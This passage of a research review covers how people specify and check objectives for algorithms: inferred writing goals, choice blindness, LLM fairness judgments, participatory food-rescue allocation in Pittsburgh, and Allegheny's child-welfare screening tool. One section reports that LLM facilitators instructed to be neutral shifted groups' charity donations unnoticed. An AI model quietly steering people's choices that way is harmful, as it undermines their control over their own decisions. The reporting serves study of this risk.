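| Third inferred objective | 25.4% |
| The participant's own | 2.2% |

Together, the two results imply that in at least a third of cases (76.6% − 42.9% = 33.7%), the participant rated the top objective as accurate but considered a different goal more important. In those cases, an optimizer that pursued the top objective would have worked on the wrong goal with the person's approval.

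The participants had not written an objective before they saw the software's suggestions, so their ratings show only that they recognized a goal as reasonable. Almost anyone with a draft on the screen would agree that they wanted to make it clearer. Lam and colleagues warn against treating the 97.8% who picked an inferred goal as a measure of accuracy, since clicking is easier than typing. A stricter test would have some people write their goal first. It would also mix in plausible goals inferred from other people's screenshots, to see whether those got high ratings too.

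The inferred objectives were still somewhat useful. In 66.1% of comparisons, people preferred feedback written with their chosen objective to feedback from the same model without one. In a smaller study with 17 people working on their own writing, one participant had no goals at first, then found that some of the suggestions matched what they wanted. The participant may have discovered a preference by seeing a suggestion, as MeetMate's users did when they saw a proposal, or the software may have supplied the goal.

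In those sessions, the researchers saw people quickly confirm a goal unless it was noticeably wrong. More than 70% of participants said they had enough control over the software. Yet some hovered over a setting, or talked about changing it, and then left it alone. Changing a setting took several clicks and sometimes a wait of several minutes.

### Why a plausible restatement gets approved

People can fail to notice when software replaces a choice they have just made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and pick the better one. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected answer as their choice, and they had to justify it. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person praised a swapped answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

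Psychologists call this choice blindness. Some 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, for example in a questionnaire afterwards. They had little at stake, and a head nurse would probably care more about her roster. But the page showed them one answer with nothing to compare it with, and software that restates an instruction and asks for approval can do the same. Displaying the user's own words next to the restatement might help, though Wu didn't test this.

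A complete and correct restatement may not be enough either, because the reader still has to work out what it will lead to. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 people, most of them unfamiliar with formal logic. Participants saw the starting position of a simple capture-the-flag game and a set of rules for the blue team's moves, shown as formulas, English text or a decision tree. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win.

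Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so approving all of them would have been slightly more accurate. People tended to approve rules that allowed the blue team to lose, and they were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The English version made no significant difference. Participants had a reason to try, since they earned a bonus for each correct answer.

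The English in that experiment was a literal, line-by-line translation of the formulas. A fluent summary would be easier to read but could leave out the detail that matters. The participants struggled mainly to predict consequences, and many of the specialists who wrote rewards for Booth and colleagues' hungry and thirsty agent also failed to do this.

Adding a warning to the text may not solve the problem. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how language models respond when a user gets a fact wrong. Participants rated the accuracy of a statement before and after reading a model's reply. Most forms of correction didn't reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate. Some were indirect, and others mixed the correction with agreement. Suppose a health worker asks to prioritize women with technical problems and gets the reply "Good idea! I've focused on women facing technical barriers,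 using phone ownership as a guide." The reply discloses the substitution, but she could easily miss it.

People sometimes notice that a specification doesn't capture what they meant. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants specified rules for arranging objects and, when asked, tended to disagree that their rules captured what they had intended. Software that inferred the rules from examples of correct arrangements was more reliable than the participants' formal rules or their written descriptions.

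### A facilitator for charity donations

People may also trust a process more than its effects justify. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) analysed how 879 participants divided $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Participants worked in groups of three for three rounds. In each round, every member worked alone to divide a budget among three of the charities. The group then discussed the choice in a text chat for five minutes, and each member divided the budget again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final donations.

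The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three language models as facilitators of the chat. The second, with 675 people, compared groups without a facilitator to groups with one of two kinds, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One kind summarized the members' views, and the other watched for problems such as a silent member or a hasty agreement and responded mostly with questions. The researchers instructed both to be neutral. The participants set all the percentages themselves.

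The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 100 means all three members chose the same split and 25 is about what chance would produce. The table gives averages for the second experiment.

| Facilitator | Agreement before chat | Agreement after chat | Rise | "I felt heard", out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 80.7 | 28.9 | 4.5 |
| Summarizing | 50.4 | 82.2 | 31.8 | 4.4 |
| Asking questions | 51.1 | 77.5 | 26.4 | 4.4 |

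Neither facilitator made a statistically significant difference to agreement. There wasn't much room for improvement, since at least half of the groups without a facilitator ended in complete agreement.

Looking back over the three rounds, participants preferred having a facilitator. The researchers report that this preference was statistically significant, which matters because two of the three options included a facilitator, so a simple majority would mean little. People who said they cared how the money was divided were less likely than others to prefer the round without a facilitator.

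Many participants praised the facilitators for including everyone. But with a facilitator, the ratings they gave right after each round were no higher, and messages were no more evenly spread among members. Members also wrote slightly less, an average of 14 messages per chat instead of 15.

The facilitators changed where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one, than with none. An equal split would give each charity 33 points, so the larger shift is about a sixth of an equal share. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. It made 18 comparisons, across nine charities and two facilitators, and about one would pass the usual 5% test by chance. These two shifts passed a much stricter test (p < 0.001), so they are probably real. Parisi and colleagues also report that Gemini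 raised donations to an animal charity in the first experiment, but every group in that experiment had a facilitator, so the comparison is weaker.

Based on the transcripts, the researchers attribute this to facilitators often repeating the splits that members had proposed. Repetition can make an unusual proposal look like a serious option or make it the starting point for bargaining. If one member suggests giving a charity nothing, a summary may present that idea as equal to the others, and nobody has a reason to object because the summary is accurate.

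Repetition is probably not the whole explanation, because the questioning facilitator was associated with the larger shift even though it was not instructed to summarize. An experiment with a facilitator that never repeats numbers would help settle this.

Whatever the cause, the groups could hardly have noticed the shift. Each group saw only its own split, which looked like any other, and the 5.5-point shift appeared only when the researchers compared the average across many facilitated groups with the average across groups that had no facilitator. The shift doesn't prove that the facilitated groups chose wrongly, since what they would have given without a facilitator isn't a measure of what they truly wanted. But an organization that used such a facilitator for real budgets would need to leave some groups without one to find out whether it was changing how groups divided the money.

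### A model's idea of a fair share

Vague instructions leave more room for this kind of influence. A head nurse who types "share the weekend shifts fairly" hasn't said what fair means, so the language model has to choose a definition. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) examined how closely models' judgments of fairness match people's. The researchers used answers from 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada, who had imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items, and put the same questions to language models.

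In one example, a pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket that he values at $73. His share is proportional because it is worth more than a quarter of the total ($59). But another pirate might hold the diamond, the radio and the stone bust, which the first pirate values at $101. The first pirate would prefer that share, so the division isn't envy-free. Both definitions are standard in the theory of fair division, but they give different results here.

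Models gave the same yes-or-no answer as the matching person 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. No model could have matched everyone, because people often disagreed with one another. The models matched the most common human answer to each question 60% to 82% of the time. Newer and larger models did no better. GPT-5.6 Terra matched individual answers 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the much smaller Phi-4. Agreement was highest for very small and very large shares, where people also agreed with each other.

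The models also tended to be stricter than people, and the form of the question mattered. Some participants decided whether their share was acceptable. Others chose whether to keep it or swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted keeping it as judging it fair.

| Who judged | Share called acceptable | Share kept when offered a swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 63% | 26% |
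| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

The researchers analysed the written reasoning of three of the models, including DeepSeek-R1. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually applied a rule such as proportionality or envy-freeness. When asked whether to swap, their reasoning was mostly about their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. A roster system's idea of fairness could therefore depend on how its developer phrased a prompt that the head nurse never sees. Han and colleagues recommend having the model report which criterion it used.

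This is indirect evidence about rosters. The models judged their own shares instead of dividing things among others, and the experiment left out need, merit and past disadvantage, which matter a great deal in health care. Still, it is a reason not to let a model define "fairly".

### Checks that show consequences

*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) describes several ways people can miss a choice an AI has made. The software may hide the choice or display it where it is hard to spot. People may also see it without recognizing it as a choice, because it looks like a plain fact or because the software always makes the same one. A better check would therefore reveal the choice by showing people its consequences. A check for the health worker who asks for help for "the women who need it" could do this in several ways.

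| Kind of check | What the health worker would see |
|---|---|
| Restatement | "I will give priority to the women who most need a call." |
| Outcomes | Asha and Bina get calls. Chitra and Divya don't. |
| Contrasting case | A call raises Asha's chance of listening from 10% to 15%, or Chitra's from 50% to 80%. Who should get it? |
| One changed word | With "benefit" instead of "need", the calls would go to Chitra and Divya. |

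The restatement fits both readings of her instruction, so she would approve it whichever one the software was using. The other checks let her see that there are two. With thousands of women, a chart by group would have to replace the list of names, as on the dashboard for the Indian programme.

A contrasting case must be one where the readings lead to different choices. If one woman had both the higher risk and the larger gain, she would be chosen under every reading, and the health worker's answer would not show which reading was meant. The cancer researcher who asked for a patient whose stage had changed was looking for a case that would show the difference.

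Changing a word can also show that the software ignores it. If "strongly prefer older women" produces the same calls as "slightly prefer older women", the translator probably ignored the strength of the preference. But a change that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the requests, should not change the list. Some language models failed this requirement in the tests on rosters.

However, people comparing options can miss flaws that the options share. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* cites a study in which people reviewing two prototypes commented on the differences and neglected what the prototypes had in common. If every option uses phone ownership as a stand-in for poor reception, comparing them won't reveal the substitution. The software would also have to state plainly which parts of the request its data can't represent.

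Some indirect evidence supports checks of this kind. Moore and colleagues' participants chose more consistently between health proposals when they had charts, and MeetMate's users objected to bad meeting times although they couldn't see the code behind them. But no experiment seems to have tested whether group charts, contrasting cases or changed words help people catch a wrong objective. To test this, researchers could ask health workers to write their own instructions, secretly replace half of the resulting formulas with wrong ones, and give different participants different checks. They would need to count how many wrong formulas people caught and how many correct ones they rejected.

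## Food rescue in Pittsburgh: the people affected build the rule

A head nurse can confirm that an objective matches what she meant, but her staff also have to work under it. Participatory design tries to give the people affected a say in the objective. In Pittsburgh, researchers used it to build a rule for sharing out donated food, and the people who gave, carried and handed out the food specified much of the rule.

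### From Scandinavian workplaces to machine learning

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) traces participatory design to the 1970s, when workers in Scandinavia helped design the technology they would use in their jobs. According to *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023), the tradition grew out of labour organizing and sought to even out power between designers and users as well as to make better tools. Its workshops use prototypes, games and role play so that people without technical training can show what a tool should do.

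The approach later spread to health care, city planning and machine learning. Some machine-learning projects hold traditional workshops. Others collect people's preferences and combine them using social choice theory, which is mostly what the Pittsburgh project did.

### Choosing what the rule may consider

412 Food Rescue is a non-profit that moves food from shops and canteens to organizations such as food pantries and shelters. A donor calls when food is about to expire, a dispatcher picks a recipient, and a volunteer drives the food there. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports that a dispatcher may handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. Dispatchers often chose recipients that were convenient or that they remembered from recent deliveries, and 20% of the recipient organizations got 70% of the donations.

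The non-profit wanted an algorithm that would reduce this workload and spread the food more fairly, but its staff weren't sure how to weigh need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so the nearest recipient may serve people who are better off, but sending food further means longer drives for volunteers.

Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. Three were the staff who oversee the matching, eight worked for recipient organizations, six were volunteers and six worked for donors. None had a background in programming. They received $10 an hour.

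The first step was to choose the factors the rule could consider. The researchers took these from interviews for an earlier study by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. They kept the factors that people had mentioned most often and that had reliable data:

- travel time
- the number of people the organization serves
- income, poverty and access to fresh food in the neighbourhood it serves
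- the time since its last donation
- its total donations over three months
- whether the food is a common type, such as bread, or a rarer one, such as meat

The researchers left out each organization's type and address, because these might hint at its clients' race, gender or age and lead to biased answers. So the participants' concerns shaped the list, but the researchers decided what was on it.

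### A model of each person's judgment

Each participant then answered 40 to 50 questions called pairwise comparisons. Each showed two imaginary recipients, described by the factors, and the participant chose which should get the donation. From these answers, software estimated a weight for each factor and added the results into a score:

score = w₁ × travel time + w₂ × poverty rate + …

In an invented example, a volunteer's choices suggest that driving ten extra minutes is worthwhile to reach an area where the poverty rate is ten percentage points higher. The model then subtracts one point for every ten minutes and adds one for every ten percentage points, without the volunteer having to name these weights. A pantry ten minutes away in an area with 10% poverty scores 0, and one 30 minutes away in an area with 50% poverty scores 2, so the second gets the food. The method assumes that people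 answer somewhat randomly when two scores are close, so one inconsistent answer has little effect.

Participants who wanted to go further wrote their own rule by giving points to each factor, tried it on a few pairs, and adjusted it. Thirteen of them then chose to answer more comparisons to retrain the first model.

Next, a researcher showed each participant graphs of how both models scored every factor, without revealing which model was which. The researcher also went through the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answers to 50 new comparisons. The participant then chose the model that better represented their views.

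| | Model learned from choices | Rule written by the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with new answers (14 people) | 83% | 78% |
| Lowest and highest agreement | 56% and 94% | 68% and 92% |
| Participants who chose it | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Random guessing would agree 50% of the time. The learned models had an advantage because many participants had retrained their models after writing their rules, so those models reflected the participants' latest thinking.

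People don't always want the model that best matches their answers. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose the rule he had written, which matched 76% of his answers, over a learned model that matched 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case choices.

The objective people expressed also depended on how they were asked. One staff member favoured short travel times when she compared recipients, because she was thinking of daily operations, but favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote a rule. She chose the model learned from her comparisons. Her written rule appealed to her as an ideal, but she said that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

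### A vote among the models

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all eligible organizations, and the software combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With m organizations, first place earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and so on down to 0 for last. The organization with the most points ranks first. The Social Choice Language Model applied welfare rules to the clauses of one person's instruction, but here the rankings represent different people.

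The groups have different weights. All but one of the participants thought a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to 412 Food Rescue's staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Most gave the staff the largest share because the staff run the service and know all of it. Nearly everyone, including the donors, put donors last or joint last.

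Suppose there are three possible recipients, called Ash, Birch and Cedar, and the members of each group agree with one another.

| Group | Votes | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
| Recipient organizations | 24 | Cedar | Birch | Ash |
| Volunteers | 19 | Cedar | Ash | Birch |
| Donors | 11 | Cedar | Ash | Birch |

Ash gets 46 × 2 + 19 + 11 = 122 points, Cedar gets (24 + 19 + 11) × 2 = 108, and Birch gets 46 + 24 = 70. Ash wins, although three of the four groups, together holding 54 of the 100 votes, put Cedar first. If each group had one vote, Cedar would have won with 6 points, against 4 for Ash and 2 for Birch.

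The example also shows a known weakness of the Borda rule. If Birch were closed that day, Cedar would beat Ash by 54 points to 46. So which of those two gets the food depends on whether Birch is open, even though no group ranks Birch first. Lee and colleagues chose the rule because it is simple and works well despite errors in the estimated preferences. Participants liked that it gave every organization a score, and one called it "very democratic", but three found it hard to think of an alternative to compare it with.

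Each group's votes are divided equally among its members, so each of the three staff members has about 15 votes and each of the eight people from recipient organizations has 3. The staff also make the final decision. The software shows a dispatcher the top 12 organizations, with their scores and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher picks one. Almost all participants wanted a person to make the final choice. One staff member said a computer would never know that people at a certain place love peaches and make peach pies.

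Eight participants, including four of the six donors, dropped out before the session in which people inspected their models. Their models' votes still counted, although these participants never got to choose between two versions of their model.

### Who would have received the food

The researchers ran the finished rule on 1,760 real donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers.

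| | Dispatchers | Participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organization | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organization | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index of inequality | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income where the food went | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

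The Gini index is 0 if every organization receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all. Choosing recipients at random gave 32. The participants' rule spread the food much more evenly, sent more of it to poorer areas, and shortened the typical trip. It could improve on both need and distance probably because the dispatchers' habits had served neither goal especially well.

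The simulation accounted for opening hours and the types of food each organization handles, but it didn't test whether an organization would have accepted a donation or whether a volunteer would have made the trip. Dispatchers have to deal with refusals from both, so the real improvement could be smaller. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of participation, because researchers who chose sensible weights for distance and poverty themselves might have done as well. The non-profit was not yet using the rule when the paper appeared.

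The interviews are better evidence of what participation added. Staff discovered that some of them favoured mid-sized organizations and others large ones. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave the recipients' needs equal weight. All the participants said involving several groups increased their trust and made the rule seem fairer. One donor said this was partly because he had come to know and trust the researchers. But one volunteer trusted the non-profit less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food.

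### When the right answer isn't on the list

A pairwise comparison doesn't let people answer "none of these". *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) illustrates the problem with San Francisco's school assignment system. From 2011, families ranked the schools they wanted, and an algorithm was designed to satisfy as many of their preferences as the available places allowed. The district had hoped for more diverse classrooms, but the system made segregation worse, and in 2018 the district voted to replace it.

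Families could choose from 72 elementary schools, but researching them took time, and a distant school was of little use to a family without a car or a school bus route. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, but they couldn't express that by ranking existing schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated. Robertson and Salehi conclude that satisfying individual preferences doesn't necessarily achieve what a community wants.

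The food-rescue comparisons have a similar limit. A pantry worker asked which of two pantries should get a load of bread can't answer that both have enough bread but each needs a refrigerator.

But the criticism applies less strongly to Pittsburgh than to San Francisco. San Francisco parents ranked schools for their own children, whereas the food-rescue participants judged which donation would do the most good. The participants also influenced the factors and weights, and Robertson and Salehi cite the project as an example of this wider kind of input. Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can build trust when people have roughly equal power, but they would also like families to discuss a system's aims and see what a change would do. In 2014, San Francisco officials rejected a proposal to give local students higher priority after seeing simulations that indicated it would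 make access less equal.

### Trust without power

Sloane and colleagues warn against "participation-washing", in which an organization gains legitimacy by inviting people to take part but gives them little influence. For example, some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, but planners may hold them and ignore what people say. They also point out that much participation is unpaid work that people hardly notice, such as labelling photos to get past a website's security check. They call for long-term partnerships in which the people affected help make decisions, though they doubt that companies can easily offer such partnerships.

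Delgado and colleagues studied how much influence people have in practice when they take part in designing AI systems. They reviewed 80 published projects that used participatory methods and interviewed 12 researchers behind such projects.

| What participants could do | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
| Influence the type of model, its inputs, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
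| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Decide against using AI | 0 |

The zero is partly due to how the researchers chose the sample, which excluded projects that had decided against AI. But the other figures show that most projects consulted people on narrow questions. Of the 68 projects that collected preferences or values through methods such as surveys and interviews, 57 did so only once. Project leaders chose who took part in 74 of the 80 projects. Interviewees blamed short deadlines, limited funding and managers' priorities. Some argued that a little participation is better than none, but Delgado and colleagues disagree when it exploits people or replaces more meaningful participation.

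By this standard, the Pittsburgh participants had unusual influence. They helped set the objective, and most of them met the researchers at least four times. But 412 Food Rescue had already decided it wanted an algorithm, and the people who eat the food had no part in the design.

*WeBuildAI* gives reasons for leaving out the clients of recipient organizations. The organizations don't usually tell clients where the food comes from, so clients know little about how the service works. 412 Food Rescue also had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. Eight staff members from these organizations represented the clients instead, although one worked at an animal shelter. All but one of the study's participants were white, and the household income of those who reported it averaged $65,700. The researchers planned to include clients in later work.

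Participants trusted the non-profit more even before the rule had redirected any donations. That trust will have been justified if the rule later sends more food to people who need it. Otherwise, the project will have produced the legitimacy without power that Sloane and colleagues warn about.

### Whether people would give the same answer again

A model of someone's judgment can also become outdated. In *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe a project in which a participant's model would keep voting for an unspecified time, even if the participant's preferences changed. In their later survey, a researcher working on a resource-allocation system said that many participants' priorities had changed greatly by the end of the process, and compared modelling them to "trying to hit a moving target".

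Researchers have studied this most directly with kidney transplants, where there are too few organs for everyone who needs one. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants chose between pairs of imaginary patients in ten separate sessions, and some pairs came up repeatedly. How consistently people answered the repeated pairs was linked to how hard they found the choice and, less strongly, to how long they took.

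A person who changes an answer may have made a mistake or changed their mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) can help separate the two because it showed participants the same six pairs of patients twice in every session. Someone who gives different answers within one session is probably unsure or not paying attention, while someone who is consistent within each session but changes between sessions may have reconsidered.

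Explaining a choice can change it. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which four participants changed their minds about whether a fact mattered while talking about it. One first said that the number of hours a patient could work after a transplant shouldn't count, but then began using it as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

People's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. Suppose a person gives their usual answer to each question 90% of the time and the opposite answer the other 10%. They will agree with their own earlier answers 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and even a perfect model of their usual answers will match only 90% of new ones. The 83% average in Pittsburgh could therefore mean that the models missed something or that the participants were inconsistent. Repeating some of the 50 test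 questions would have helped show which.

The kidney studies used imaginary patients, and people who work with food donations every week may have steadier views than the participants in those studies. The food-rescue participants could also revise their models, so some of their changes were improvements. But if a model will be used to vote on a person's behalf for years, someone has to check with that person from time to time that it still reflects their views.

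### Kiva employees speak for borrowers and lenders

In an open discussion, people don't have to choose between two options. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues held three workshops at Kiva, a non-profit whose website lets people lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers around the world. Kiva's software recommends loans to lenders, so it affects which borrowers they notice. Nine employees from five departments discussed what would make search results and personalized emails fair.

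They raised points that a list of factors would probably have missed. One said that lenders might prefer a borrower with a large, clear, smiling photo, which would be unfair to other borrowers. Another suggested rotating the loans, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls so that every seller gets a turn in the best spots. A third worried about "playing God" by deciding for lenders which loans deserve support.

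But the discussions didn't produce an objective. Each workshop agreed on three measures of fairness. The most popular were how many lenders come back and how often loans get funded when they are about to expire or nearly complete. Nobody could predict how improving one measure would affect the others. One employee proposed starting with some weights, seeing what happened, and adjusting them. The researchers plan to put the measures on a dashboard to help staff discuss such trade-offs.

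Kiva's employees spoke on behalf of borrowers, lenders and the local organizations that arrange the loans. The researchers had no access to lenders' details, for privacy reasons, and involving borrowers from many countries would have raised practical, language and ethical difficulties. The employees will also decide what to change. They know the service well, but they have their own interests. They argued that retaining lenders helps borrowers because it leads to more loans. A borrower whose loan is rarely recommended might not agree that this makes the system fair.

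### What comparisons and sentences can express

Neither comparisons nor free text is better for everything a person might want to say about who should get a donation.

| What the person wants to say | Pairwise comparisons | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| How much extra driving a poorer area is worth | Software can estimate it from choices | Hard to put into words without a number |
| "An organization's size shouldn't matter" | Only indirectly, through many consistent choices | One sentence |
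| "I can't decide" | Only if the software offers that answer | Easy to say |
| "Neither, they need a refrigerator" | Impossible | Easy to say, but a rule for matching donations can't act on it |
| "Send the peaches to the people who make pies" | Impossible unless peaches and pies are among the factors | Easy to say, but the software needs data on who makes pies |

Comparisons suit trade-offs that people can judge but not put a number on. Free text suits reasons, exceptions and objections to the question, but a language model has to fill in whatever the person leaves out, and its choices may not match theirs. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) compared 12 language models with people on who should get a kidney when one patient had a harmful habit, such as heavy drinking. People and models rated that patient's responsibility for the habit almost identically,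 averaging 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose at random. The models were answering as study participants rather than translating instructions, but someone who typed only that patients are responsible for their habits could still get a rule they didn't expect.

Indecision is also hard for language models to reproduce. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that further training made them express it more often, but not reliably in the right cases.

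Another option is to show people several finished rules and let them pick one. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, did this with models that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Across the range of models, reducing a measure of racial disparity in errors from 158 to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651. Seeing such trade-offs helped people without technical training understand them, but these people chose very different models, so a group would still need a way to combine its members' choices.

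The methods can also correct one another. One food-rescue volunteer had sometimes favoured small organizations and sometimes large ones without noticing. Writing a rule led the volunteer to decide that size shouldn't matter. A new set of comparisons then tested that principle on particular cases.

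## Child-welfare screening: who was never asked

In Pittsburgh's food-rescue project, the people affected helped write the rule. The surrounding county, Allegheny, uses a much better-known algorithm, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help staff decide which reports about children to investigate. Neither frontline workers nor families wrote its objective. An investigation can end with a court taking a child from its parents, and a decision not to investigate can leave a child in danger.

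### What the tool predicts

When someone reports a concern, a call screener gathers the facts and recommends whether to investigate the family, and a supervisor decides. Reports of abuse or severe neglect always lead to an investigation, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). The tool matters for the remaining reports, and it scores each one from 1 to 20.

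*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version, which replaced the first in late 2018. The data for each child included 451 facts about the family and the report, from sources such as child-welfare, jail, probation and birth records. Software selected 126 of these and weighted them to predict as well as possible whether a court would place the child outside the home within two years. A child with a score of 20 is in the top 5% for predicted risk. If a report names several children, staff see the highest score.

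The tool's prediction target works much like an objective because it determines which families look urgent. The tool itself only makes predictions, so it isn't an optimizer like the one that chooses which mothers to call. The score can also set the default decision. If it is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor who disagrees has to justify this in writing. When Vaithianathan and colleagues wrote, the default applied to 24% of reports.

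The target is a proxy because the county can't observe all harm to children, only what officials did about it. In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 reported children, of whom 100 are in serious danger. Officials find 80 of these children and place them in care in the first neighbourhood, where families have more contact with public agencies, but find and place only 40 in the second. A perfect predictor of placement would put the average risk at 8% in the first neighbourhood and 4% in the second, although the danger is the same.

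Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge this concern and checked the scores against hospital records. The table shows the odds of a hospital visit after a high-risk report as a multiple of the odds after other reports. Cancer serves as a check because abuse doesn't cause it.

| Reason for visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
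| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The scores have some link with injuries, though a weaker one for Black children. Vaithianathan and colleagues found only a weak overall link with cancer, and conclude from this that the tool identifies only children at risk of abuse-related injuries. But among children who weren't Black, the link with cancer was statistically significant and at least as strong as the link with abuse, so a high score for them may partly reflect something other than abuse.

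The county commissioned the tool, and a research team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology designed it. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years. The designers dropped this target in 2018, partly because repeated calls often come from custody disputes, and partly because reporting is the step at which Black children are most over-represented. Call screeners had also found that high scores on this target often didn't match the cases they thought worth investigating. So staff influenced the objective, but only after the tool had been in use for two years. The county says it engaged the community before the launch, but that isn't the same as letting families choose what the tool predicts.

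The tool was still in use in autumn 2026. NCCPR's *The machine has labeled you as high-risk* (December 2023), a post by a campaign group that opposes the tool, reported that the US Department of Justice was asking questions about it. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* now describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The county's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) had described it as the likelihood of a foster care placement. If the score still predicts placement, the new wording hides the fact that placement is being used as a proxy for harm, and a parent reading it would have no reason to ask about the difference.

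### What call screeners were trying to do

In July 2021, researchers watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the county's office. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) and *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) both draw on these visits.

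The workers mainly wanted to know whether a child was safe now. They asked whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds, and whether anyone at home was violent or using drugs. The designers had meant a two-year forecast to complement this short-term view. Some workers liked the idea but didn't know how to combine the two, while others thought the decision to investigate shouldn't depend on long-term risk.

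Several also rejected placement as a measure of harm. One said most children who go into care do so because of conflict with their parents, not abuse. Another pointed out that the county's involvement raises the chance of removal, because only the county can remove a child.

Workers overrode the score when they knew something it left out. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low but a relative who raised concern was visiting. Cheng and colleagues watched a caseworker handle a report about a boy that had the maximum score of 20. The boy was already in custody, so an investigation would have achieved nothing. Under the tool's first version, supervisors declined to investigate 21% of the children it flagged for mandatory investigation.

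The county told workers little about the model so that they wouldn't adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Workers figured out what they could by betting on scores and by running the tool with and without a particular relative. Many of their guesses were right, but some workers thought every extra person on a report raised the score, when extra children lowered it.

Workers also felt pressure to agree with the tool. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode it, and some workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they had followed a score against their own judgment. When workers sent in criticism, they tended to get back an explanation of why the score was right. One call screener said the tool had never changed their recommendation, then changed one in front of the researchers after seeing a high score.

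Thirteen people in one office are a small sample, but a study using a different kind of evidence found similar results. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. They complained that the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context, but they didn't oppose such tools on principle.

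### The dispute over racial disparity

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. They found that the gap between Black and white children was much smaller in the workers' decisions. Shortly before the paper was published, county staff told the researchers that they had used the wrong files and that some identity numbers contained errors. The county supplied new data, and the team published a second analysis, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

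| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First analysis** | | | |
| Before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers using the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Tool alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| **Second analysis** | | | |
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
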